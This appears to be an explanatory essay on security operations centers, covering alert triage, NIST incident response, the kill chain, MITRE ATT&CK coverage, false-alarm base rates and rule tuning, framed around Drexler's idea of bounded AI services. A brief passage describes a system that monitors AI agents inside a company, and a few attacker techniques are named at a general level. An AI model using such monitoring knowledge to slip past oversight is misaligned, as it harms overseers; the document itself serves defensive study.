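# Detection, Triage and Response in Security Operations, and Whether Defense Can Be Done by Bounded Components

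## What a security operations center does and why its division of labor matters

A security operations center (SOC) is the team, with its tools, that watches an organization's computers, accounts and networks for intruders and responds to any it finds. A large company or government department may run its own. A smaller organization may pay an outside firm, called a managed provider, or add the work to its IT staff's duties. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from an American non-profit research organization, reports that there are thousands of SOCs and that no two are organized exactly alike. They nevertheless divide the work in a similar way. Software records activity and checks it for patterns that suggest an attack, analysts sort through the matches, and a smaller number of people deal with the real ones.

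A SOC also needs authority. MITRE advises that executives sign a charter setting out what the SOC is for and what it may do. Without one, an analyst who wants to disconnect another department's machine can only ask that department to agree.

The US government's reference text on incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now in its third revision. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between events, adverse events and cybersecurity incidents. An event is anything observable that involves computing equipment or services, such as a login or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure counts. A cybersecurity incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently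 endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks or is about to break the law or the organization's security rules. Much of a SOC's work is finding the few incidents among a very large number of events.

### One alert from start to finish

At 9:40 on a Tuesday, an accounts clerk at a hypothetical manufacturer with two thousand employees opens an email attachment that looks like a supplier's invoice. The document starts PowerShell, a scripting tool that comes with Windows, and runs a script that downloads a program from a web address.

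Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on the laptop records all of this. EDR runs on each computer, logs which programs start and what they connect to, raises alerts on some of that activity, and can cut the computer off from the network. Such recorded activity is called telemetry, and firewalls, mail servers and login systems produce their own. MITRE rates data from endpoints (the computers themselves) as generally more informative than data from network traffic. In the clerk's case, a network sensor would show an encrypted connection to a website, one of thousands that morning, while the EDR record shows that a Word document started the program that made the connection.

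The records then go to the SIEM (security information and event management), the system that collects logs from across the organization, runs detection rules on them and lets analysts search them. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), from the Australian government's cyber security center (ASD's ACSC), points out that sources use different names for the same field ("src_ip" in one log, "sourceAddress" in another) and record times in different time zones, so someone has to reconcile them before a rule can work across sources. Missing logs also limit detection. If an organization forwards logs from only ten of its twelve Active Directory servers, which manage accounts and permissions, activity recorded only on the other two cannot trigger any rule in the SIEM.

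Some months earlier, an engineer at the manufacturer wrote a rule that raises an alert whenever Word starts PowerShell. The rule checks process records, and at 9:41 it produces an alert, a short message giving the rule's name, the machine, the account and the time. The match is correct, but there may be no attack, because some companies use document templates that start scripts for legitimate reasons. An alert with a harmless cause like this is called a benign trigger, and in most SOCs harmless alerts far outnumber real intrusions.

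The alert now becomes a ticket in a queue, and before anyone can judge it somebody has to add context, a step that practitioners call enrichment. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe what this involves from the inside, since two of the researchers joined the SOC of a large university as analysts during a study of about fourteen months. A typical alert there called for a chain of lookups:

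1. Check the outside address against services that track hostile addresses.
2. Search the SIEM for the internal machine that had communicated with it around that time.
3. Look up which physical device held that machine's network address at that hour, since addresses are on loan and pass from device to device.
4. Look up the person who registered the device.

Each query depended on the answer to the one before, and the systems did not exchange data, so analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. The judgment at the end took a small fraction of the time. For the manufacturer's alert, the same queries identify a laptop in accounts, a clerk with ordinary permissions, and a web address registered four days ago that no other machine in the company has contacted.

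The next step is triage, in which an analyst either closes the ticket for the enriched alert or passes it on as a suspected incident for deeper investigation. The analyst on shift phones the clerk, who remembers the invoice and says that nothing happened when he opened it. The analyst also knows that the accounts department has no template that starts scripts. Local knowledge like this often settles a case. At the university, one rule kept matching a default web domain for tunnels, which people use to make a private machine reachable from the internet. Each alert looked odd by itself, but analysts there knew that students run their own devices and routinely set up tunnels, which they could not have learned from a lookup.

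The analyst escalates the ticket, passing it to a more senior colleague. Most SOCs have tiers of analysts for this purpose. (Nelson and colleagues use "escalation" for any increase in the resources or time given to an incident, and "elevation" for bringing in higher management.) The senior analyst searches the SIEM for everything the laptop and the clerk's account have done since 9:40, and finds that at 10:05 the account logged in to a warehouse file server that the clerk had never used. So the intruder has the clerk's password and is spreading from the first machine to others, which is called lateral movement. This meets the criteria the company wrote in advance for declaring an incident, so the senior analyst declares one, and the company appoints an incident commander (NIST's term is incident lead) to run the response.

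The commander first has to work out how far the intruder has got. Nelson and colleagues consider this one of the most challenging parts of the work, and recommend checking other likely targets for signs of the intruder as well as the machines known to be affected. A team that skips the wider search may clean two computers and leave the intruder active on a third indefinitely.

Containment stops an attack from spreading. It takes the commander's picture of the incident as input and produces isolated machines and disabled accounts. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software can do part of this by running playbooks, which are responses written in advance as steps and branches, across many security tools. ASD's ACSC lists quarantining a system, blocking traffic and revoking credentials among the actions SOAR can automate, and warns that a badly configured platform may treat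 ordinary behavior as an incident and disrupt the business. The manufacturer therefore lets its playbook isolate laptops and disable ordinary accounts, but not act on servers. The playbook isolates the laptop and disables the clerk's account within a minute of the commander's order.

Disconnecting the warehouse server is a different sort of decision, because every truck that leaves the site needs a packing list from it. Nelson and colleagues note that an organization's leadership may keep authority over high-impact actions such as shutting down critical services. This company's leadership does, so the commander phones the head of operations. They also have to decide whether to cut the intruder off now or watch for another hour. By watching, they could learn more about what the intruder is after, but the intruder would have more time to compromise other systems. They disconnect the server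 at 11:20, and the warehouse writes its packing lists by hand until evening. Technicians wipe the laptop, reset passwords and restore the server from a backup, after checking the backup for traces of the intrusion.

The last step is the review, in which the commander writes an after-action report on what happened, what the team did and what it learned. The report leads to changes in the earlier steps. The company blocks Word from starting any scripts, and the engineer writes a new rule for accounts that log in to the warehouse server for the first time.

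### The official picture, then and now

This description makes incident response a sequence of steps that loops back at the end, roughly as NIST drew it in 2012. The previous revision of its guide showed a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that they replaced it because incidents are now frequent and do far more damage, and recovery often takes weeks or months. In 2012, incidents were relatively rare, most were narrow in scope, and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two.

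The 2025 revision instead uses the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover policy, knowledge of the organization's own risks, and safeguards. These activities are continuous and support incident response but aren't part of it. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. Organizations apply lessons from any of the six functions as soon as they learn them, so in the invented case the engineer would write the new rule on Tuesday afternoon, while the investigation was still running. The revision also no longer describes the technical details of response, on the grounds that they change too often and vary too much between organizations for a fixed publication to keep up.

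Two of its recommendations complicate the picture of a line of separate stations. One concerns the people involved, who may include lawyers, press officers, human resources staff, the owners of affected systems and outside providers, each with authority over, and a view of, part of the incident. The other is that organizations should not handle incidents in order of arrival, because their resources are limited. Somebody has to rank the incidents by factors such as the importance of the machines, how far the attack has advanced and who seems to be behind it. Nelson and colleagues describe this weighing of risk and priority as perhaps the most critical decision point in the process, and it is hard to do for someone who sees only one ticket.

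### Four tests of a bounded component

Most of the parts in the story have narrow jobs. The question of whether a whole defense could consist of such parts also comes up in debates about advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people need not build highly capable AI as one general agent pursuing its own goals in the world. They could instead build it as a collection of services that perform tasks for clients, each delivering bounded results with bounded resources in a bounded time. Drexler's model case is translation. A translator may need very broad knowledge, but the job ends once the text is translated. Larger services would employ and coordinate smaller ones, and some would develop new services. Drexler lists computer security among the possible services, and in a later chapter sketches AI security services strong enough to keep the world physically safe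 from AI agents that do not share human values.

Security operations let us check, on a much smaller scale, whether bounded components can handle defense. Organizations already split the defense of their networks into parts and run those parts every day against opponents trying to get past them. The question is how much of that defense the bounded parts do, and where a person or system must still form a single view of what the attacker is trying to achieve.

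Answering this question requires a way to tell a bounded component from an unbounded one. Four tests are enough, and they apply equally to software, an employee's role or an outside company.

1. Who sets its task? Someone else may specify the task completely, or the component may work out for itself what needs doing.
2. Who chooses what evidence it looks at? Drexler treats limits on information as a basic means of control, since a component cannot do a task that requires information it lacks.
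3. Which actions may it take? The range runs from sending a message to shutting down a business.
4. Does it keep an aim after the task ends? A translation system has no stake in what becomes of the translation.

The tests apply to the role, not the intelligence of whatever fills it. The analyst who phoned the clerk has general abilities and plans of her own, but her employer can still give her a bounded job.

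The engineer's detection rule passes all four easily. The engineer set its task in a line of code. It receives process records and cannot request the clerk's email. Its only action is to raise an alert. The engineer wants to keep intruders out, but the rule keeps no aim from one record to the next, so after matching at 9:41 it handles the next record exactly as it would have without the match.

The incident commander's job is much less bounded. The company assigns the incident, but the task changes as the commander learns more, from one laptop at 9:41 to a stolen password and a warehouse server an hour later. The commander also decides what evidence to seek, and can ask for mail logs, another conversation with the clerk, or news of similar attacks on other firms. Only the commander's actions are firmly limited, since acting on the server required approval from the head of operations. Every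 smaller task in the response serves the aim of getting this intruder out and keeping them out, and that aim remains even if any of those tasks fails. If the intruder comes back on Thursday through a different account, the commander treats it as part of the same incident. The aim officially ends when the organization declares recovery complete, which may be months away.

These two cases are easy because the four answers mostly agree, but the answers can differ. Banstola and colleagues also built an AI assistant for the university's analysts, which investigates a ticket and drafts the report. It chooses each lookup based on the last result, so it has a good deal of freedom under the second test. It has very little under the third, because it can call only a fixed set of read-only functions. A run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the SOC's systems.

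## How attacks are divided into stages and techniques

To know that the rule should check for Word starting PowerShell, the engineer at the manufacturer needed some idea of how attacks usually go. Most SOCs get this from two frameworks: the kill chain, which divides an attack into stages, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of methods that real attackers have used.

### The kill chain

Three analysts at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin introduced the first of these. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term "kill chain" from US military doctrine on attacking targets. They were worried about espionage by well-funded groups that try again and again for years. Such an intruder, they argued, has to get through seven stages:

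1. Reconnaissance: choosing targets and researching them, for example through conference proceedings and mailing lists.
2. Weaponization: packing a remote-control program, and code that exploits a software flaw, into something like a PDF.
3. Delivery: getting the file to the victim by email, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: getting the code to run, through the flaw or by tricking the user.
5. Installation: placing the remote-control program on the machine, so that access lasts.
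6. Command and control: connecting that program to an outside server, from which a person gives it orders.
7. Actions on objectives: doing what the intruder came to do, usually stealing data, or using the machine to reach others.

Each stage depends on the ones before it, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain". A mail filter that blocks the delivery stops the attack even if the attached exploit is brand new. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that these attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders.

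This is plainly right for a single attempt, but repeated attempts are a harder case. Suppose defenders have an independent 30% chance of stopping an intruder at each of the last five stages. One attempt then succeeds about 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power), but an intruder who makes ten attempts has an 84% chance of getting through at least once. The paper answers that real attempts are not independent. New tools and servers cost money, so attackers reuse them, and defenders can recognize what they reuse. The claim therefore depends on defenders learning from each attempt faster than the attacker changes methods.

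Their example is a series of three attempts that Lockheed Martin's response team saw in March 2009. On March 3, five people received an email that seemed to come from an employee of a professional society for aerospace engineers. The attached PDF exploited a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that Adobe had disclosed but not yet fixed, and would have installed a backdoor. A second email, about a missile defense conference, came the next day. The team could block it because it had the same sender address, exploit and backdoor as the first. The analysts still analyzed the email and noted that its sender had connected from a different internet address.

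The third email, on March 23, had the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup". The sender and recipients were new, and the attached PowerPoint file exploited a flaw that Microsoft did not yet know about. But the sender had connected from the address that the analysts had noted on March 4, and the backdoor inside the file was identical to the earlier ones. The team stopped the attack at the delivery stage. Microsoft did not release a fix until May 12.

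This is good evidence that studying a failed attack can be useful, but little evidence of how often it is. The team chose the case, and its records might omit attempts that shared nothing with earlier ones because no one noticed them.

### ATT&CK

The kill chain has only seven stages, too few for an engineer to work out what to look for. ATT&CK is much more detailed. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, trace it to exercises on a closely monitored part of MITRE's own network, in which one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. Both teams needed a common list of what intruders do. MITRE's researchers drew up the first version in 2013 and published it in 2015, with 96 techniques.

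The catalog is hierarchical. A tactic is an attacker's short-term goal, a technique is a means of reaching that goal, and many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. A procedure is what a particular attacker did. For example, MITRE's *Volt Typhoon (G1017)*, the entry for a Chinese state-backed group, records that the group ran the Windows commands "net user" and "quser" to list the accounts on a machine, citing a US government advisory from February 2024. This procedure is listed under the technique of account discovery, which falls under the tactic of discovery (learning about the victim's network).

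The catalog's entries come from intrusions that somebody investigated and reported. This keeps speculation out, but also makes it lag behind attackers who use new methods.

Version 20 of ATT&CK came out on October 13, 2026. Its section on company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). For years, each technique came with a few paragraphs of detection advice, which every analyst read but no engineer could easily use, according to ipninichuck's *From Text to Telemetry* (2025). SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) reported that version 18 added detection strategies, which are general approaches to catching a technique, and analytics, which adapt them to a particular platform such as Windows. Version 20 lists 703 strategies and 1,770 analytics for company networks.

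### One intrusion described both ways

Suppose the manufacturer's technicians later examined the clerk's laptop. They found that the downloaded program had created a scheduled task, so that Windows would keep restarting it, and that something had read passwords from the laptop's memory. The two frameworks would describe the morning like this:

| What happened | Kill chain stage | ATT&CK tactic | ATT&CK technique |
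|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk received a false invoice | Delivery | Initial access | Phishing |
| Word started PowerShell | Exploitation | Execution | Command and scripting interpreter |
| The program created a scheduled task | Installation | Persistence | Scheduled task/job |
| The program contacted a server for orders | Command and control | Command and control | Application layer protocol |
| Something read passwords from memory | Actions on objectives | Credential access | OS credential dumping |
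| The clerk's account logged in to the warehouse server | Actions on objectives | Lateral movement | Remote services |

The kill chain keeps the events in order, but it groups everything the intruder did after gaining control of the laptop into the last stage, even though the company's hardest decisions were about those actions.

ATT&CK separates those later steps, but its labels don't show what order they happened in or whether one led to another. The order of the rows in the table comes from the technicians' timeline. The intruder may have taken the clerk's password from the laptop's memory and used it on the server, or a second intruder may have bought the password weeks earlier and happened to log in that morning. The labels would be the same in both cases, but the company should respond differently, because wiping the laptop would do nothing to stop a second intruder on the server.

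Neither description gives the intruder's ultimate purpose, since "lateral movement" is only a short-term goal. The intruder may want to encrypt the server and demand a ransom, or to copy the customer list, and the head of operations would have liked to know which before deciding whether to disconnect the server.

MITRE has recognized part of this problem. In *Attack Flow*, Cunningham and Robbins (2026) note that a list of techniques does not show how the actions relate or what made the next step possible. Their tool lets analysts draw an intrusion as a diagram of actions and the conditions that connect them. The newest version can use AI to draft the diagram from a written report, and can also suggest techniques that often occur with those already found. Analysts still have to check the draft against the evidence, because a step that usually follows another may not have happened in this intrusion.

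### ATT&CK as a checklist

ATT&CK lists techniques as separate, numbered entries, which makes them easy to count. Many organizations mark the techniques they have a detection rule for in green on a chart, and call the green share their coverage. Security companies advertise their products the same way.

At the USENIX Security conference in 2024, Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, tested whether this number means much. They compared the rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as they stood in October 2022, when ATT&CK had 191 techniques. Each product had at least one rule for between 48% and 55% of them. But the vendors themselves rated many of those rules as low or medium risk, and busy analysts are likely to leave such alerts until last. Counting only high-risk rules, Splunk's coverage fell from 52%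 to 25% and Elastic's from 48% to 26%. (Carbon Black rates severity instead of risk, and its fall on that scale was much smaller, from 55% to 46%.)

Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the products, and the researchers read MITRE's descriptions to find out why. For 21 of them, no detection method looked effective. Another 13 are aimed at systems, such as cloud servers, that software on employees' computers cannot monitor well. Eight take place on third-party platforms, such as when an attacker researches staff on social media. A vendor that wrote rules for all 53 would show more coverage, but its product would probably be worse because many of the new alerts would be false.

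Virkud and colleagues then looked at 37 threats, such as a particular piece of malware, for which at least two products had rules. The products agreed on only 37 of 296 technique labels, or 12.5%. Some of the disagreement may arise because malware does many things and two vendors may detect different ones. But Elastic and Splunk also have nearly identical rules that raise an alert when someone runs nslookup, a standard tool for looking up internet names, with certain options. Elastic labeled its rule as command and control, while Splunk labeled its own as exfiltration, meaning the theft of data. Two analysts looking at the same event could therefore form different ideas of what the intruder wanted just because their employers had bought different products.

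The labels also change when MITRE reorganizes the catalog. In April 2026, version 19 split the defense evasion tactic into stealth and defense impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains how customers can find the rules they need to relabel. Relabeling can change a coverage chart even though the rules still detect the same things.

MITRE agrees with much of this criticism. Strom and colleagues had already written that covering every technique is unrealistic. Intruders run ipconfig to see how a machine connects to the network, but so do people fixing a broken connection. Strom and colleagues therefore advise recording its use without raising an alert each time. When Virkud and colleagues took their results to MITRE, staff pointed to guidelines against treating ATT&CK as a bingo card, and one staff member argued that inconsistent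 labels might be a good thing. That defense is fair when ATT&CK is used to explain an event, which may well have two reasonable descriptions, but it doesn't help a buyer compare two coverage percentages.

MITRE also evaluates commercial products by imitating a known group's attack. It declares no winner and asks readers to study the details of each detection. But Virkud and colleagues found 12 vendors advertising their results, often as high-level coverage figures. The consultancy NetSPI calls the evaluations a "small-scale demonstration", which seems right, because a product that catches one version of a technique may miss another.

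*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), a more recent paper from MITRE, tries to measure this gap. It divides each technique into "implementations", which are ways of carrying it out that differ in what the computer does. For example, an intruder can create a scheduled task through PowerShell, through the schtasks program, or by editing the Windows registry directly. If a technique has eight implementations and the rules detect two, coverage is 2/8, although the old chart would show green. Feffer also scores how hard each signal is to evade and how well it separates attacks from ordinary activity. Signals often do well on one score and poorly on the other. A rule that looks for a known malicious filename rarely flags ordinary activity, but an attacker can evade it by renaming the file.

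Even a perfect score on this measure would be about techniques, but an organization wants to know whether it would catch an attack. The kill chain argument applies here because an intrusion uses many techniques, and a defender who reliably catches one of them early and acts on it can stop the rest. A company with half the chart green may therefore be safe or helpless against a given attacker, depending on which half. It also has to act on the alert, which does not always happen, as US Senate staff showed when they applied the kill chain to the 2013 breach of the retailer Target.

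### Attacks without malware

The kill chain's stages describe an attack by an outsider who has to get a malicious program in. A dishonest employee already has an account and can go straight to the seventh and last stage. Someone who buys a password and logs in to a company's cloud email from a browser can skip nearly as much, and there may be no infected file to block and no backdoor to find. A defense built to stop intruders before the last stage has very little to catch in these cases.

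In fairness, Hutchins and colleagues were writing about espionage, and they cited other researchers' separate staged models for insiders. ATT&CK works better because it does not require every attack to pass through every tactic, and MITRE extended it to cloud systems in 2019. Trend Micro's *Key Insights on SHADOW-AETHER-015 and Earth Preta* describes a scenario in MITRE's 2025 evaluation in which the attacker moved from compromised computers into the cloud. ATT&CK is still weak on insiders. Some of their actions will match a technique, but MITRE built the catalog from the behavior of outsiders.

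Better labels do not solve the problem of detecting attackers who use only legitimate tools. A rule for "net user", for example, would have to distinguish an intruder's use of the command from every administrator's. The group Volt Typhoon largely avoids custom software. According to MITRE's *Dark Reading* note on its intrusion at a utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, the attackers entered through a year-old firewall flaw and went undetected for more than 300 days.

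### What the frameworks make possible

The two frameworks make it much easier to divide the work of detection, despite their faults as measures of security. An engineer can write a rule for scheduled tasks using a few fields of telemetry, without knowing who might attack or why. Someone at another company can write the rule for stolen passwords, and a third person can test both. Each of these rules is a bounded component, like the manufacturer's rule about Word and PowerShell.

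Dividing an attack into steps does not help a defender when a single step contains too little information to judge. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) calls a technique ambiguous when its traces cannot show whether the intent was malicious. To judge such a technique, a defender needs context, such as who was acting and at what hour, what else happened before and after, or which groups are attacking the industry. A rule can add context by requiring several steps in a fixed order, but the paper found that the complexity and cost of such rules often outweigh the benefits, and that few organizations use them. When defenders do not know exactly what the attacker will do, the paper suggests watching for several suspicious techniques on the same machine or account, in any order.

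That adds one more component, which processes the others' output. It can still be narrow, since counting alerts on a laptop doesn't require a theory of the attacker. The analysts in March 2009 did something harder when they treated emails about missile defense and celebrity makeup as one campaign. Hutchins and colleagues say that a core aim of studying campaigns is to understand what the intruders want, which means tracking their targets over time and examining any data they steal.

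## How detectors produce alerts and why most are false alarms

The three main kinds of detectors are signatures, behavioral rules and anomaly detectors. They differ in how much their makers have to know about an attack in advance.

A signature requires the most knowledge, because someone must already have linked specific content to an attack, such as a sequence of bytes or the address of a hostile server. When a file or piece of network traffic matches that content, the signature raises an alert that names the threat. Matching is quick, but it misses attacks that nobody has described yet, and harmless content can match too. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), an analyst describes a signature that searched web traffic for "drop table", a database command that attackers type into web forms to delete data. One client sold a product called a drop table, which the analyst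 took to be a folding side table, and every sale raised an alert.

A behavioral rule takes in a record of what a program or account did, and gives out an alert that names the behavior. The manufacturer's rule about Word and PowerShell is of this kind, and it would match even if nobody had ever seen the script before. Many engineers write such rules in Sigma, a text format that software translates into the query language of a particular SIEM. In Sigma, the rule could look like this:

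```yaml
title: Word starts PowerShell
logsource:
    category: process_creation
    product: windows
detection:
    selection:
        ParentImage|endswith: '\winword.exe'
        Image|endswith: '\powershell.exe'
    condition: selection
level: high
```

- `title` is the name that the analyst sees on the alert.
- `logsource` and the two lines under it limit the rule to records of programs starting on Windows.
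- `selection` contains two tests. `Image` is the program that started and `ParentImage` is the program that started it. Both tests must succeed, and `endswith` means that the folder doesn't matter.
- `condition` tells the SIEM to raise an alert whenever the selection matches.
- `level` is the author's estimate of how serious a match is.

An anomaly detector uses past activity to build a statistical model of what is normal for each computer or user, so it needs no description of any attack. It scores new activity by how unusual it is and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold that someone has set. The clerk's account had never logged in to the warehouse server, so an anomaly detector might have caught the login at 10:05 without a rule about warehouses. It might equally have raised an alert about a clerk who was covering for a sick colleague.

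### The base-rate problem

A very accurate detector of any kind can still produce mostly false alarms. Axelsson explained this with Bayes' rule in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

Let I mean that a record belongs to an intrusion, and A that it raises an alert. Tests of a detector measure its detection rate, P(A|I), which is the share of intrusive records that raise an alert. They also measure its false alarm rate, P(A|not I), which is the share of harmless records that do. But an analyst with an alert on the screen wants to know P(I|A), the probability that the alert is real. Bayes' rule gives it:

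P(I|A) = P(A|I) × P(I) / [P(A|I) × P(I) + P(A|not I) × P(not I)]

The top of the fraction stands for the real alerts and the bottom for all alerts. The result depends on the base rate, P(I), which is the share of all records that belong to an intrusion. The base rate is a property of the network, so improving the detector doesn't change it.

Axelsson imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users that produces a million records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, make 20 intrusive records and a base rate of 20 in a million. If the detector catches 70% of them, there are 14 real alerts a day, and the number of false ones depends on the false alarm rate:

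| False alarm rate | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 14 | 0.14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 14 | 12% |
| 1 in 71,000 | 14 | 14 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 14 | 58% |

For half the alerts to be real, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so the false alarm rate must be the detection rate multiplied by 20/999,980. That is about 1 in 71,000 for this detector, and 1 in 50,000 for one that catches everything. Even if this detector correctly ignored 99.9% of harmless records, nearly 99% of its alerts would be false.

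Detecting more attacks does little to raise the share of alerts that are real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, going from 70% to perfect detection raises that share from 58% to about two thirds. Axelsson also doubted that it would be good enough for half of alerts to be real. Studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

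The two intrusions a day were only an assumption, and with fewer, a larger share of alerts would be false. Suppose that each day the manufacturer's computers start ten million programs, and a sales department template makes Word start PowerShell ten times. The rule's false alarm rate is then one in a million. If a real attacker triggers the rule once a year, analysts will still see about 3,650 harmless alerts for each real one.

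### What the alerts in a working SOC were

The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alerts that were false. It is not a false alarm rate in Axelsson's sense, although people often call both the "false positive rate". The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners, 14 of whom agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and then interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs, most of them managed providers. The interviewees used "false positive" for very different things, and many of their complaints were about benign triggers. For instance, one set of signatures correctly found outdated versions of Java, but many companies had a lot of outdated Java and had decided to accept it.

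Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), put numbers on this. They studied the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research center in Illinois with more than 17,000 users, and obtained 115.6 million alerts that its network monitoring tool had produced between 2018 and 2022. For the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onward, they also worked out the causes:

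| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The researchers matched successful attacks to the SOC's own incident reports. They counted an alert as a failed attempt if the SOC's automatic system had blocked the sender and the activity was not known to be harmless. To identify benign triggers, they reviewed each type of alert with two SOC analysts and marked only the clear cases, so the real share of benign triggers is probably higher.

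Even the total of 1,114 alerts overstates how visible the successful attacks were. One compromised database server accounted for 1,101 of these alerts, because the intruder used it to scan other machines and guess their passwords. The other two successful attacks in the period produced 13 alerts between them.

These categories call for different remedies. The furniture sale was a plain false positive because the signature misidentified what had happened, and a better signature could fix that. Yang and colleagues did not count such cases separately, but most must be among the unknown alerts, so plain false positives probably make up less than a quarter of the total.

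In a benign trigger, the rule correctly identifies what happened. At NCSA, 2.7 million of these alerts came from outside firms that were testing the center's defenses with its permission. A tester's scan looks like an attacker's because the tester is doing the same thing, so the SOC has to know the tester's addresses to tell them apart. A more precise description of scanning would not help. Another 2.6 million alerts reported that some logging had failed, and 1.4 million were mostly about websites that the center hosted for joint projects with other organizations.

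A failed attempt involves a real attacker but often leaves an analyst with nothing to do. Nearly all the failed attempts at NCSA were scans for vulnerable machines. The center's automatic blocking handled 45% of all alerts, including some benign triggers, but almost 14,000 alerts a day remained.

NCSA's network is unusually open so that outside researchers can use its computers, and the data leave out alerts from EDR and other tools. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organization at only about 100 alerts a day, though it also cites reports of well over ten thousand. The exact shares will differ elsewhere, but the interviews at other SOCs also suggest that benign triggers are the largest group.

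Benign triggers also appear in newer kinds of monitoring. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors the AI agents working inside a company. Human reviewers judged 34% of the sessions it sent them to be real problems and 49% to be false positives. The other 17% were correctly flagged but harmless, and came mostly from the company's own security testers. Earlier stages of the system had already picked out these sessions, so the 34% is not comparable with NCSA's 0.01%.

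### Why local context is missing

The person who wrote a rule has often never seen the network it runs on. Organizations buy or download collections of rules, some with tens of thousands of entries. *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 people at nine organizations who write or manage rules for network traffic. The interviewees valued outside collections for their breadth but complained about the noise. One vendor had added a rule that treated any use of SMB1, an outdated file-sharing protocol, as malicious. SMB1 has known weaknesses, but many companies still used it for ordinary work, so the rule flooded a provider's SOC with alerts.

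A SOC's own engineers know more, but colleagues don't always tell them what they need to know. Analysts at one SOC in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues investigated a surge of strange network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had mentioned. Another team investigated a client's heavy traffic to a different company before learning that the client had just bought that company. At NCSA, the most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented.

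The records that a detector reads contain none of these facts. An engineer can add some of them to a rule after someone has discovered them, but they go out of date, so the analyst who receives the alert has to do much of this work.

### Anomaly detectors outside the laboratory

An anomaly detector could in principle learn on its own what is normal in a given organization, but only two of the 20 practitioners in the 2022 survey used tools based on machine learning.

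Sommer and Paxson gave the best-known explanation in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is good at recognizing things that resemble its examples, while an anomaly detector is supposed to find attacks unlike any seen before. Ordinary network activity also varies enormously, so unusual events happen all the time and few are hostile. When the detector raises an alert, a high score gives the analyst little idea of what the intruder may have done.

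The rarity of attacks makes this worse. When Axelsson compared published tests with the required false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, every anomaly detector's rate was at least ten times too high. Axelsson added that a patient attacker could gradually shift the model until it classified hostile activity as normal.

The datasets for building and testing detectors also leave out much of what a SOC sees. They usually contain ordinary traffic and simulated attacks, labeled "benign" and "attack". Yang and colleagues point out that the 76% of NCSA's alerts that were failed attempts or benign triggers fit neither label well. Labeling them as attacks trains the model to raise more alerts that nobody needs, while labeling them as benign trains it to ignore activity that looks just like an attack.

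Machine learning seems to do better when it works on alerts instead of raw records. Roelofs et al. (2024) trained a model to combine weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and it found all 592 attacks with two false positives. This fits Axelsson's arithmetic, since attacks make up a much larger share of alerts than of records, so the model can be useful even with a higher false alarm rate. But a model that works on alerts cannot find an attack if the detectors before it raised none.

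Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, write that detection rules still dominate in practice because people can read them and adjust them bit by bit. According to Vermeer and colleagues, by 2010 researchers were predicting the end of such rules.

### How engineers tune rules, and what they lose

Engineers call this adjustment tuning, and it rarely ends. Long and Evans traced the histories of 6,859 rules in two public collections and found that engineers had changed what about 56% of them match. Engineers had gone back and forth on between a quarter and a third of the rules, making some changes to catch more attacks and others to reduce false alarms. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* (2026) argues that keeping the rules up to date is the main bottleneck in a mature SOC, and that triage rarely is.

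The basic difficulty is deciding how specific to make a rule. A broader rule catches more variants of an attack but also flags more harmless traffic. One engineer told Vermeer and colleagues that there were too many web shells (small programs that let an intruder control a web server) to write a rule for each, so the engineer looked for a pattern that would cover perhaps 80% of them.

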